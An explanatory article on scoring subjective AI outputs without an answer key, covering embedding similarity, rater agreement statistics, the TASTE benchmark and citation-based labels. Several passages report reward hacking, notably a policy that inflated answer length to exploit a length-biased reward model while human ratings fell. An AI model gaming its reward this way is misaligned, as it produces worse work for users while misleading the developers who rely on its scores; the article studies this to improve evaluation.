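# Evaluating subjective AI judgements without ground truth: what embedding similarity and other proxies can certify

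## Judging quality when there is no answer key

Evaluating an AI system requires a set of outputs and a rule for scoring them. For an arithmetic problem or a coding exercise, the rule can be an answer key, where a program compares the answer with the right one or runs the code against tests. The key supplies ground truth, a label that settles whether an output is right, independently of anyone's preference. Much of what people ask language models to write, such as film recommendations, headlines and research proposals, has no answer key. These outputs can be good or bad, and readers can often tell which of two they like better, but there is no correct version to compare them with.

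Developers still want numerical scores for these outputs. They need to know whether a new version of a system writes better than the old one. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and shifts towards the ones that score well, also requires a score for every attempt. Asking people each time is slow and expensive, so developers calculate a stand-in, often the similarity between the output and an example text. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that related texts lie close together. The score is the closeness of the two embeddings, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

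Researchers commonly divide tasks into verifiable and non-verifiable ones. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, calls a task verifiable when one can measure correctness against a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. Developers use the same distinction when they build training systems. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images and text, describes strict correctness checks for tasks with ground truth and learned models of preference for open-ended writing. The two categories are not cleanly separated. Code that passes every test can still be unreadable, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of training on human preferences, notes that automatic checks usually capture only a narrow notion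 of quality. Non-verifiable tasks can also lack an answer key for quite different reasons.

### Why the key is missing

Sometimes a right answer exists but is slow or expensive to obtain. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a study of how well AI agents choose a direction in long tasks, gives the example of a clean piece of code and a hasty one. Both pass the same tests at first, but the clean one later proves easier to change. The researchers go back through records of finished work, find points where it could have gone two ways, hide everything that came afterwards and ask a model to choose. Because skill in execution and circumstances also affect how a project ends, the researchers define the better direction as the one with the better expected outcome. The paper calls the ability to choose well "taste", but the choice has a right answer that becomes clear with time, so the task is hard to score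 but not subjective.

In other tasks, several answers are acceptable. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 37,426 short English queries from chatbot users by whether they allow one valid response or many. The model classified 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. The proportion is rough because a model did the sorting, but it suggests that chatbots commonly receive requests without a single right answer.

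People's preferences can also differ over the same outputs. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgements per item, compared with about three in a typical dataset of this sort, and found that raters often disagreed about which of two responses was better. For some pairs, the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

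These last two situations are different but easily confused. One reader may be content with any of five recommendations, so it is unfair to mark an output down for not resembling one particular example. If two readers rank the same pair of recommendations in opposite orders, an average over readers describes neither of them. From here on, "subjective" covers both situations but excludes answers that could be checked with enough time or money.

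Disagreement between raters does not by itself show that a task is subjective. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define subjective tasks as those with several plausible labels rather than a single valid one, and they separate the sources of disagreement. An input may be ambiguous because context is missing. For example, whether a reclaimed slur counts as hate speech depends on who wrote it. An input may also have a clear meaning but admit several valid perspectives, as when readers of "I hate boomers" disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech at all. Or a rater may have stopped paying attention. More context can resolve the ambiguity and better quality control can catch inattention, but neither will make people with different perspectives agree. Hiring experts may not produce agreement either, and *Why Expert Alignment Is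 Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as part of what there is to study rather than as noise in the data.

None of this makes taste arbitrary. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, invoke Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, asked three human experts to compare pairs of designs and texts, and the experts agreed completely on the book, brand and technology pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the pairs were too easy. That seems right, so a figure for human agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the outputs were.

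### A running example

Suppose a streaming service has a system that writes short film recommendations. A viewer names a few films they liked and describes their mood, and the system picks one film and explains in about sixty words why it might suit them. Version A is in use. The developers have built version B and want to know whether to switch. They have a film critic's recommendation for each request in a test set. This example and any results given for it are invented.

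Even this small task mixes the situations above. Whether the film lasts 94 minutes is a matter of fact. Dozens of films might suit the request. If two viewers type the same words, one may enjoy a wry, allusive paragraph that the other finds tiresome.

The target is the quality that the developers want to judge or improve, which in this example is how good the recommendation is for the viewer who asked for it. A proxy is a measurable score that they use in place of the target. The critic's text is a reference, an example output with which they compare others. A judge is a language model prompted or specially trained to score or compare outputs. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, and the reward is the number it is trained to increase.

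Developers have to choose a target before they can measure anything, and they can choose the wrong one. If the service decided that a good recommendation is one that gets clicks, a sentence hinting at a shocking twist would score very well. Wu and colleagues warn against treating what people engage with as what is good, and they exclude engagement data from their test labels, but they did not test how much engagement and quality differ.

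*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how training on proxies goes wrong, defines when a proxy misrepresents its target. For a request *x* and an output *y*, *r\**(*x*, *y*) is the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and *r̃*(*x*, *y*) is the proxy. Under the survey's definition, the reward is misspecified whenever *r̃* fails to preserve the preference ordering that *r\** induces. A proxy can therefore use an unusual scale and still be serviceable if it ranks the better recommendation above the worse one.

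### How automatic scores became rewards

Automatic proxies for quality are older than chatbots. In 2002, evaluating a machine translation by hand could take months. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, offered a quick alternative that counts the word sequences an output shares with professional reference translations. A system could inflate this count by producing only a few safe words, so they included a brevity penalty, which they wrote "prevents cheating". *ROUGE* (2004) applied the same idea to summaries. Word overlap gives no credit for a good paraphrase, so *BERTScore* (2019) compared embeddings instead. Later, researchers used models as judges. *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark for visual design, traces concern about these judges' biases to Zheng and colleagues (2023), who compared model judges with people on dialogue quality and found that the order and length of the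 answers could sway the models. Researchers also began to train on the scores. The BERTScore paper already mentions a summarization system that another group had trained with the metric, and Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, used ROUGE, BERTScore and two learned scorers as rewards in otherwise similar training runs.

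### Measuring with a proxy and training on it

The difference between measuring outputs with a proxy and using its score as a reward is larger than it looks. When developers use a proxy to measure, the outputs already exist and the score cannot change them, so the proxy only has to rank them roughly correctly. Some of its errors will be harmless. If it slightly overrates warm adjectives, but versions A and B use about equally many, the comparison is still valid.

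Training removes that protection. The policy writes recommendations, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. If adjectives raise the score, the policy can keep adding them even when viewers would prefer fewer. Past some point, raising the proxy score lowers the quality it was meant to measure, which researchers call over-optimization. Wang and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

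*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that a learned reward model is also limited statistically, because it has seen only a finite set of examples. As the policy changes, it produces texts less and less like those examples, and the reward model has to extrapolate. A test on last month's outputs therefore covers the texts on which the reward model was most likely to be right.

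One of the rewards Li and colleagues used to train a small language model was GRM-LLaMA-3B, a scorer that had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. During training, the reward rose with the length of the answers, and by step 60 the model was filling the entire 1,024-token limit (a token is a word or piece of a word). The average response grew from 194 words to 710. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the trained model an average of 3.99 out of 5, up from 3.59 before training. Human raters, who could not see which model had written each response, gave it 2.55, down from 3.21. The raters were four of the paper's authors and covered only 150 prompts, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the two average ratings moved in opposite directions. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4's bias towards long answers, a bias it shared with the reward it was supposed to check.

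### Four claims

A developer with a score that looks good may want to draw any of the following conclusions, listed in order of strength.

1. The output is close to a reference.
2. The score agrees with human judgement on existing outputs.
3. Version B is better than version A.
4. The score still tracks quality after a model has been trained on it.

Closeness to a reference depends only on the two texts and the formula used to compare them. Version B's recommendation may have a similarity of 0.9 to the critic's, but viewers may well prefer a recommendation for a different film in a different tone. The developers can only show that similarity scores agree with human judgements by collecting some of those judgements.

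Even if a proxy agrees well with human judgements, it may do so for a bad reason. In the first round of Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the design that experts preferred was in position A in 95.6% of the 250 pairs, so a rule that always answered "A" scored 0.956. A rule based on a telltale word in the filenames scored 0.912. Genuine agreement can also come mostly from easy cases. Jiang and colleagues found that the scores of reward models and judges correlate less well with human ratings among responses that people rate as similar in quality. Successive versions of one system often differ by similarly small margins, so a proxy that reliably separates good recommendations from dreadful ones may be little help in deciding which version is better. The developers could also answer that question without a proxy, by asking viewers to compare the two versions.

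Even if B is better and the proxy scores it higher, that result only covers outputs from models that weren't trained to raise the proxy score. Evidence that the score still tracks quality after such training has to come from checking the trained model's outputs by some other method.

Measurement theorists have long held a version of this view. *DesignTaste* cites the psychologist Samuel Messick, for whom validity requires evidence for each specific interpretation of a score. On that account, it makes little sense to ask whether embedding similarity is a valid metric without saying what one wants to conclude from it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which applies the same tradition to AI agents, distinguishes between whether a score correlates with an outside criterion and whether it covers everything it is meant to measure. A score for film descriptions could correlate well with viewers'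 ratings but miss invented plot details, if viewers rarely notice them before watching the film.

Tong and colleagues' work on research proposals shows how a single project can involve several of the claims. They wanted a model that proposes research ideas with high potential impact, and used citations as the proxy for impact. From 2.1 million papers they built 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, and trained a judge to predict which paper in a pair had more citations. Their smaller judge was right on 77.3% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 58.1% before training, counting only answers that stayed the same when the two papers swapped places. That is solid agreement with citation counts, but Tong and colleagues describe citations as an imperfect signal, because an important paper can go uncited for years.

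They then used this judge as the reward for training a policy that proposes follow-up ideas. The larger trained policy beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, as decided by a majority vote of three other language models. Using separate models is better than evaluating the policy with the same judge that trained it, but GPT-4 was also a separate model in Li and colleagues' experiment, and that did not prevent the problem with the model that favoured length. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the proposed ideas experimentally, and suggest carrying out a subset of them. Until someone does, or researchers compare the ideas without knowing which model wrote them, the 81.5% is mainly a finding about what language models prefer.

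## Collecting human judgements to serve as the target

The developers of the film service need human judgements before they can test a proxy. They have to decide whom to ask and how to handle conflicting answers, and these decisions change what the labels mean. For example, "80% agreement with human judgement" could refer to one critic's quick choices or to the considered view of a hundred viewers.

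### Whose judgement counts

The critic has already written the reference texts and would be convenient to ask, but the target is how good a recommendation is for the viewer who asked for it, and a critic may enjoy cleverness that most viewers skip. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that when end users have to agree with a model's decisions, the labels should represent those users' preferences. In their case study, a technology company was choosing between two filters for a question-answering feature. Kraus and Kroll took 50 questions that the stricter filter blocked and the laxer one let through, and asked 80 people whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer. To match the people who would use the feature, they recruited fluent English speakers with a degree, aged 21 to 80, in six countries. Most answers leaned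 towards yes, so Kraus and Kroll recommended the stricter filter. A different population might have leaned the other way, so the recommendation may hold only for this company's users.

Experts are the better choice when the target depends on something users cannot see, such as an invented plot detail. Research proposals are an extreme case, since judging one requires knowing what others have tried and what is likely to work.

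### Ratings, comparisons and ties

Raters can score each output on a scale or choose between two outputs. Choosing is usually easier. Tong and colleagues used comparisons for research ideas because they saw no objective criterion for scoring one idea by itself. However, once raters have scored 100 recommendations, developers can compare any two of them, including pairs that nobody saw side by side. But raters may use the scale differently, so one may give a 3 to an output that another would give a 4.

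*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark Anthropic published in August 2026, tests how well language models predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. These researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and also ranked the proposals they saw together. To keep the scores consistent, Baig and colleagues defined 1 as a typical idea from a language model, 3 as one from a research fellow, and 5 as one from a full-time researcher. Even so, 776 of the 1,071 scores were 2s or 3s, and a scale that raters use so narrowly produces many ties.

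Raters should be allowed to declare ties, because a rater who must choose without having a preference is in effect choosing at random. Two such raters agree half the time, which pulls overall agreement towards 50%. The TASTE instructions told researchers to expect ties and asked for a few confident preferences instead of many forced ones. Developers should still report how many ties they collected, because an agreement figure that excludes ties describes only the pairs on which people had a preference. Ties are also informative. If viewers call most pairs of version A and version B recommendations equally good, the film service has learned that switching matters little.

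### How often raters agree

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, can be high by chance when both raters give the same answer to most items. Before their survey, Kraus and Kroll ran both filters on 7,795 questions, and the filters gave the same verdict on 87% of them. But one filter flagged only about 1% of the questions and the other about 13.5%. Two filters that flagged questions at random at those rates would have agreed on about 86%.

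Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each answer. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. It was 0.09 for the two filters.

Suppose two viewers compare the same 100 pairs of film recommendations and prefer the same text in 70 of them. Each viewer picks the left-hand text half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. If the developers shuffle which text appears on the left, chance agreement will always be close to a half. Kappa then only rescales raw agreement, so it is useful mainly for lopsided labels like those of the filters. For larger groups in which nobody rates everything, Kraus and Kroll recommend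 a relative of kappa called Krippendorff's alpha. Their 80 participants, who answered ten questions each, reached an alpha of only 0.21.

It is tempting to treat the viewers' 70% as a ceiling for any model judge. It isn't one. Suppose that every pair has a preference which the viewers share, and that each viewer independently reports it with probability *q* and otherwise slips. The two viewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

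*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.70,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.82. (In general, with balanced sides, *q* = (1 + √κ) / 2.) A perfect judge, which always gives the shared preference, would agree with either viewer on 82% of pairs, although the viewers agree with each other on only 70%. When the judge meets a viewer, only one party makes mistakes. A judge that agrees with a rater more often than a second rater does may therefore just be making fewer slips, and needn't have unusual taste.

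The calculation assumes that slips are independent and equally likely on every pair, but real data can violate both assumptions. Some pairs may be harder than others. If everyone agrees on 40 of the 100 pairs and viewers are evenly split on the other 60, raw agreement is again 70%, but now no judge can match a viewer on more than 70% of pairs on average, because no judge can beat chance on the split pairs. When difficulty varies but all viewers are equally reliable on any given pair, the best attainable figure is between 70% and 82%. Viewers can also make the same mistake, such as favouring the longer text, in which case their agreement overstates how well they track quality.

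A more basic failure occurs when viewers have no shared preference. Suppose viewers never make mistakes, but on each pair 82% of them actually prefer one text and 18% prefer the other. Two viewers drawn at random will agree 70% of the time, as before. The "perfect" judge now always sides with the majority, and when it disagrees with the other 18%, it is no longer correcting their errors. Agreement figures alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but developers can do so by asking the same viewers again later or asking for their reasons.

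### How many raters to ask

Extra raters help most when disagreement comes from slips. With *q* at 0.82, a majority of three viewers gives the shared preference on about 91% of pairs, and a majority of five on about 95%. When viewers are evenly split on a pair, there is no shared preference to find, but extra raters can reveal the split. Two or three votes are too few to do this reliably, since three votes on such a pair will be unanimous a quarter of the time.

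Kraus and Kroll advise developers to collect more responses when they expect more disagreement. They gathered about 16 answers per question and showed how the overall distribution of scores stabilized as the number of answers grew from 100 to 800. Jiang and colleagues' 25 judgements per item served a similar purpose. Developers on a limited budget usually have to trade off the number of raters per item against the number of items. The number of items needed to compare two systems is calculated separately.

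### Letting raters discuss: the TASTE benchmark

Raters may also talk to each other before settling on an answer. They can correct each other's misreadings this way, but a confident rater can also sway a hesitant one. Baig and colleagues designed their study to check whether discussion brought raters' answers closer to those of people who had not taken part in it.

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, inferred questions that might have motivated each proposal. The team added some questions of their own and kept 45. For each question, the model drafted 80 new proposals, and a model grader cut these to 20. A model then rated how similar each remaining proposal was to the human-written ones, and its highest similarity rating served as a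 proxy for quality. A model agent, guided partly by that score, chose three proposals per question, or 135 in all. A further step polished these to between 200 and 250 words.

Baig and colleagues thought that selecting for similarity made the proposals better but less novel. This selection also means that people judged only proposals that had passed a similarity test, so their judgements cannot show whether the test excluded good ideas that resembled nothing in the human set.

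Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, with four assigned to each question. Each researcher first scored the question's three proposals alone and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They had 90 minutes of solo work and 60 minutes of discussion for every five questions, or about ten minutes per proposal. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher with the two people in the other pair, so persuading a partner could not by itself raise a researcher's measured agreement.

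| Preferences | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, averaged with the partner's earlier score | 57% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |

Working alone, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Agreement rose to 68% only when they had discussed the comparisons and felt strongly confident in their preferences. Discussion without the confidence filter did not help. One plausible explanation is that talking made the researchers' confidence more accurate. Averaging the two partners' original scores brought no improvement, which suggests that the conversations added information. However, the samples are small. The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, and although agreement rose for all seven researchers who gave strong-confidence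 preferences after discussion, six of them contributed eight comparisons or fewer.

A language model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded conversations by their main cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. A short conversation can clear up most of these. In another 23% the researchers had different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In one exchange, a researcher defended a proposal as a simple first step while her partner found it unoriginal, and both kept their rankings even though they understood each other.

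### What filtering for agreement buys

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and those scores differed by at least two points. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. This filter left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

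Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the target answers 77% of the time. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no second researcher had scored both. For each proposal, they therefore drew one score at random from the two researchers who had not discussed it with the first, then checked which proposal scored higher. A stricter method counts only pairs for which one other researcher scored both proposals. It gives 83% agreement, the figure in their summary, but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

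Filtering makes the labels usable. If the formula for *q* applied to the original 53% agreement, even a perfect judge would match a researcher on only about 62% of pairs, which leaves little room to tell a good judge from a bad one. At 77% agreement, a perfect judge would match on about 87%. This estimate is rough because the researcher who supplied the answer was chosen for being confident and was probably more reliable than the others, but it suggests that a model could score above 77%.

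The filter also removes the hard cases. Requiring a two-point gap raised agreement on proposals for the same question from 68% to 83%, but cut the number of such preferences from 58 to 18. Most of the lost preferences were one-point differences, like those a researcher faces when choosing between two decent ideas. In the film service, the same filter would keep pairs in which one recommendation is charming and the other garbled, but drop many in which one is wry and the other plain, which may be the main difference between versions A and B.

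Filtering can inflate agreement if developers keep the items on which raters agreed and then report agreement on those same ratings. Baig and colleagues mostly avoided this by using one researcher's confidence and scores to select items, then checking agreement with other people. However, they chose the thresholds after seeing how each affected agreement in the same data, so the 77% agreement may be slightly too high.

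Tightening the instructions can also raise agreement, but raters may then consistently apply a definition that has drifted away from what people mean by the term. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who classified violence on television and worked hard to get their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

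On TASTE's 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the right proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues put the uncertainty in each model's score at roughly ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 is only narrowly above guessing. With the questions visible, it scored 69% on the 74 pairs written for different questions but 31% on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

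The gap between 60% and 77% needs careful wording because the researchers behind the answers had discussed the proposals with a colleague, and the models had not. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so matching the benchmark partly means matching that person. On 16 pairs, most of the comparisons with other researchers went against the official answer, so a model with excellent judgement might well side with the others and lose marks. The result does support the narrower conclusion that these models were poor at predicting the firm preferences of a small group of researchers who had talked things over.

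### Averaging disagreement or keeping it

When raters disagree, developers have to decide what to record. Kraus and Kroll describe several ways to handle the disagreement: take the majority vote, have the raters discuss the item until they agree, or drop it as too hard. All of these assume that each item has a single true answer, which is reasonable when people count how often a name occurs in a document. Kraus and Kroll argue that when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, the spread of answers is informative and developers should keep it.

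A majority label doesn't show how large the majority was. If six out of ten viewers prefer the wry recommendation, the label is the same as if all ten did. A service that acted on it would send wry paragraphs to everybody, including the four who dislike them. Average ratings can also hide disagreement. A mean of 3 can come from viewers who all found a text passable or from a group in which half loved it and half hated it. In their own case study, Kraus and Kroll coded yes, maybe and no as 1, 2 and 3 and took the mean for each question, so a mean of 2 could stand for general uncertainty or for an even split between yes and no.

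If the target keeps the distribution of human judgements, a judge can be scored on how closely its probabilities match that distribution. Suppose viewers split 60 to 40 on a pair of texts. One judge gives the favoured text a 60% chance of winning and another gives it 95%. Both pick the same winner, so they score equally on accuracy. Cross-entropy, one of the measures Kraus and Kroll recommend, penalizes a judge for giving a low probability to answers that people gave. It is 0.67 for the first judge and 1.23 for the second, where lower is better. The second judge scores worse because it predicted near-consensus when only a modest majority of viewers preferred the text.

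The developers may still need a single number, because they can deploy only one version or train on only one reward. They can average the judgements at that point, after seeing how the viewers disagree. If they average while collecting the data, they can never find out whether the viewers formed two groups that would each be happier with a different system.

### Borrowing an outcome as the label

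Collecting these judgements is slow, and TASTE's ten researchers produced 92 usable pairs. Other researchers skip the ratings and use what people have already done as the label. The film service could count how many people finished the film. For research, the usual label is citations.

Tong and colleagues argue for using citations because they arise from years of interaction among many researchers, so they reflect a community's verdict more than one rater's preference, and because they cost nothing to collect. They define a paper's potential impact as its expected lifetime citations, which makes citation counts a direct, if incomplete, measurement of their target. They matched papers by field and date and kept only pairs in which one paper had clearly more citations. In the training data, the counts had to differ by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. In the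 main test, the minimums were 32 citations and 50%. Like TASTE's two-point gap, these thresholds remove close calls. About 83% of the training pairs come from physics.

TastyBench (2025), a much smaller project, shows how much the choice of papers matters. Baig and colleagues list it among earlier attempts to measure research taste. It ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, on the argument that a useful method spreads quickly because others build on it. Every paper had at least 20 citations and addressed similar problems, so the ranking contained many closely matched papers and no obvious failures. The leading models of late 2025 predicted the ranking poorly. Tong and colleagues' trained judge did much better on its own test, but that test used pairs chosen to have a wide gap, so the two results cannot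 be compared directly.

The main objection to citations is that they measure attention as well as merit. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that some evaluators treat citation indicators as a gold standard, whereas academics who try to define research quality tend to avoid citations and talk about rigour, originality and significance. Articles on newly growing topics usually collect more citations than their field's average, according to *A two-stage model for factors influencing citation counts* (2025). Prestige also affects citation counts, so *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, adjusts them for how widely other researchers already cited the authors. In *Screening articles by citation reputation* (2025), mathematicians whom their peers recognize as influential had fewer total citations than a group of highly cited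 mathematicians, but dominated the top of the study's own measure of influence.

Tong and colleagues tested some of these explanations on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and on another 245 pairs that an embedding model had matched by topic. Training improved the judge's accuracy by 8 to 12 points on both sets, so a famous name or a fashionable field cannot account for everything the judge learned.

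Tong and colleagues also tested the citation-trained judge on other kinds of labels. When the label was the average reviewer score for submissions to a machine-learning conference, the smaller judge's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 79.4%. This is the better evidence that the judge had learned something about merit, since reviewers at least try to assess quality. But the pairs were easy to tell apart, because they came from the top and bottom tenths of submissions and typically differed by six points on a ten-point scale. On Altmetric scores, which track mentions in news and social media, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 82.6%. They present this as evidence that the judgement generalizes. It is equally consistent with the objection, because Altmetric measures attention, and a judge that had learned to predict attention would also improve.

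Describing the label modestly avoids part of the problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether groups of AI agents anticipate the research that a human community goes on to pursue. It claims only to measure agreement with the community's choices, and warns that a close match does not imply better research. In a separate check, experts who did not know the source assessed AI proposals that matched no human paper and human papers that matched no AI proposal. They judged these proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than the papers, so the AI and human choices differed in more than taste.

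Borrowed labels such as citations don't exist for the new ideas a model produces. Tong and colleagues therefore used language models both to reward the policy and to evaluate its ideas. If all these models favor the same features in a proposal, the policy can learn to supply those features and win without having better ideas. One of the paper's comparisons suggests this is a serious worry. When an ordinary language model with no citation training supplied the reward, the larger policy still beat its untrained version in 73.0% of comparisons, against 81.5% with the citation-trained judge. Most of the improvement over 50% therefore didn't require citation training. In a further test, the trained policy competed against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the same three models picked the winners.

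Later models from the same three developers scored between 41% and 56% on TASTE. The benchmark is small and covers only AI safety, but these scores are another reason to treat a panel of such models as weak evidence about what human experts would choose.

Judges who do not know where an idea came from can keep an evaluation from being circular. In an informal attempt in December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with an earlier system, picked the best two by hand and entered them in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. The selectors did not realize that a model had written them. One proposal ranked 37th out of 74, and the other came last.

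## How embedding similarity is calculated and what it leaves out

The film service can score each version by how close its recommendations are to the critic's. This needs no viewers and costs almost nothing. The score's meaning depends on how the encoder, the model that converts texts into embeddings, learned which texts belong together, and on how the developers compare the embeddings.

### From a text to a vector

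An encoder splits a text into tokens and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. A token's vector depends on its neighbours, so "sharp" gets one vector in "a sharp script" and another in "a sharp knife". The encoder then reduces these to a single vector for the whole text. Depending on the encoder, this is the average of the token vectors, the last token's vector, or the vector of a special marker at the start. It has the same size, typically a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, whether the text is a headline or a full page.

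Most encoders that people use to compare texts learn by contrastive training. Developers collect pairs of related texts, such as a title and its article, or a question and a passage that answers it. For each text *q*, the related text is the positive, *p*⁺, and other texts, often drawn at random from the rest of the data, are the negatives, *p*⁻. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce a loss, which Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) write out in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*:

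loss = −log [ exp(sim(*q*, *p*⁺)) / (exp(sim(*q*, *p*⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(*q*, *p*⁻))) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the negatives. The loss falls when the positive moves closer to *q* or a negative moves away. If the positive's similarity to *q* is 0.8 and a single negative's is 0.3, the fraction is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Lowering the negative's similarity to 0 raises the fraction to 0.69 and cuts the loss to 0.37.

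The developers' choice of training pairs, not this formula, determines which texts count as similar, because the encoder learns to place paired texts close together. If they pair each film's review with its plot summary, the encoder learns to group texts by film. This training doesn't reward placing two equally witty reviews of different films close together, and if one is used as a negative example for the other, training moves them apart.

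### Cosine and token-by-token matching

The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The dot product *a* · *b* multiplies the matching coordinates and adds up the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), the dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and both lengths are 3, so the cosine is 8/(3 × 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. Doubling every number in one vector leaves the cosine unchanged, because the cosine depends only on the vectors' directions.

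Embedding similarity reduces each text to a single vector before calculating the cosine, so a low score doesn't show which part of the output caused it. BERTScore instead compares the vectors of individual tokens. It matches each token in the output with the most similar token in the reference and averages these similarities to get precision. It does the same starting from the reference's tokens to get recall. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two.

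Suppose the output is "tense thriller", the reference is "slow tense drama", and the cosines between tokens are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | slow | tense | drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| **tense** | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **thriller** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Precision averages the highest value in each row, 0.9 and 0.7, which gives 0.8. Recall averages the highest value in each column, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, which gives 0.67. F1 is 0.73. Recall is low because the output has no good counterpart for "slow".

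Token matching can still hide a small but decisive difference. If an output copies a 60-word reference and adds one "not", 60 of its 61 words can still have near-perfect matches. Even if "not" matches nothing, precision could be as high as 0.98 and recall as high as 1.

### Why 0.8 has no fixed meaning

Two texts with nothing in common might have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), whose cosine is 0. If the encoder gives every text the same extra component of length 2 in the third direction, perhaps because they are all English prose, the embeddings become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). Their dot product is 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 4/5, or 0.8, although the texts are no more alike than before.

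Real encoders also give high scores to unrelated texts. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, ran ten encoders on STS-B, a standard set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. Most of the encoders gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8 to pairs that people rated below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but encoders from the E5 family gave those pairs cosines between 0.6 and 1. A cosine of 0.7 can therefore indicate a fairly close match with one encoder and no relation with another.

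However, a component that all texts share does not change how they rank by similarity. If two unit vectors have cosine *c* before they gain the common component of length 2, their new cosine is (*c* + 4)/5, which lies between 0.6 and 1 and rises with *c*. The developers can therefore still learn from comparing cosines. If version B's recommendation scores 0.85 against the critic's text for the same request, they should also score it against the critic's texts for other requests. If those scores average 0.84, the 0.85 is no evidence of a match.

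### When a few directions dominate

Similarity rankings do become less accurate when a large component of the embeddings varies from text to text for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Researchers call an encoder anisotropic when a few directions hold much of the variance in its embeddings. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 encoders and 19 similarity formulas on seven datasets of sentence pairs. It evaluated each formula by the Spearman correlation between the formula's scores and the dataset's labels, which is 1 when both put the pairs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

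Ten of the encoders spread their variance widely, and on these the best alternative to cosine improved the correlation by an average of only 0.001. In the other nine, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. On these, a rank-based formula beat cosine by 0.053, and choosing the best formula for each case raised the gain only to 0.055.

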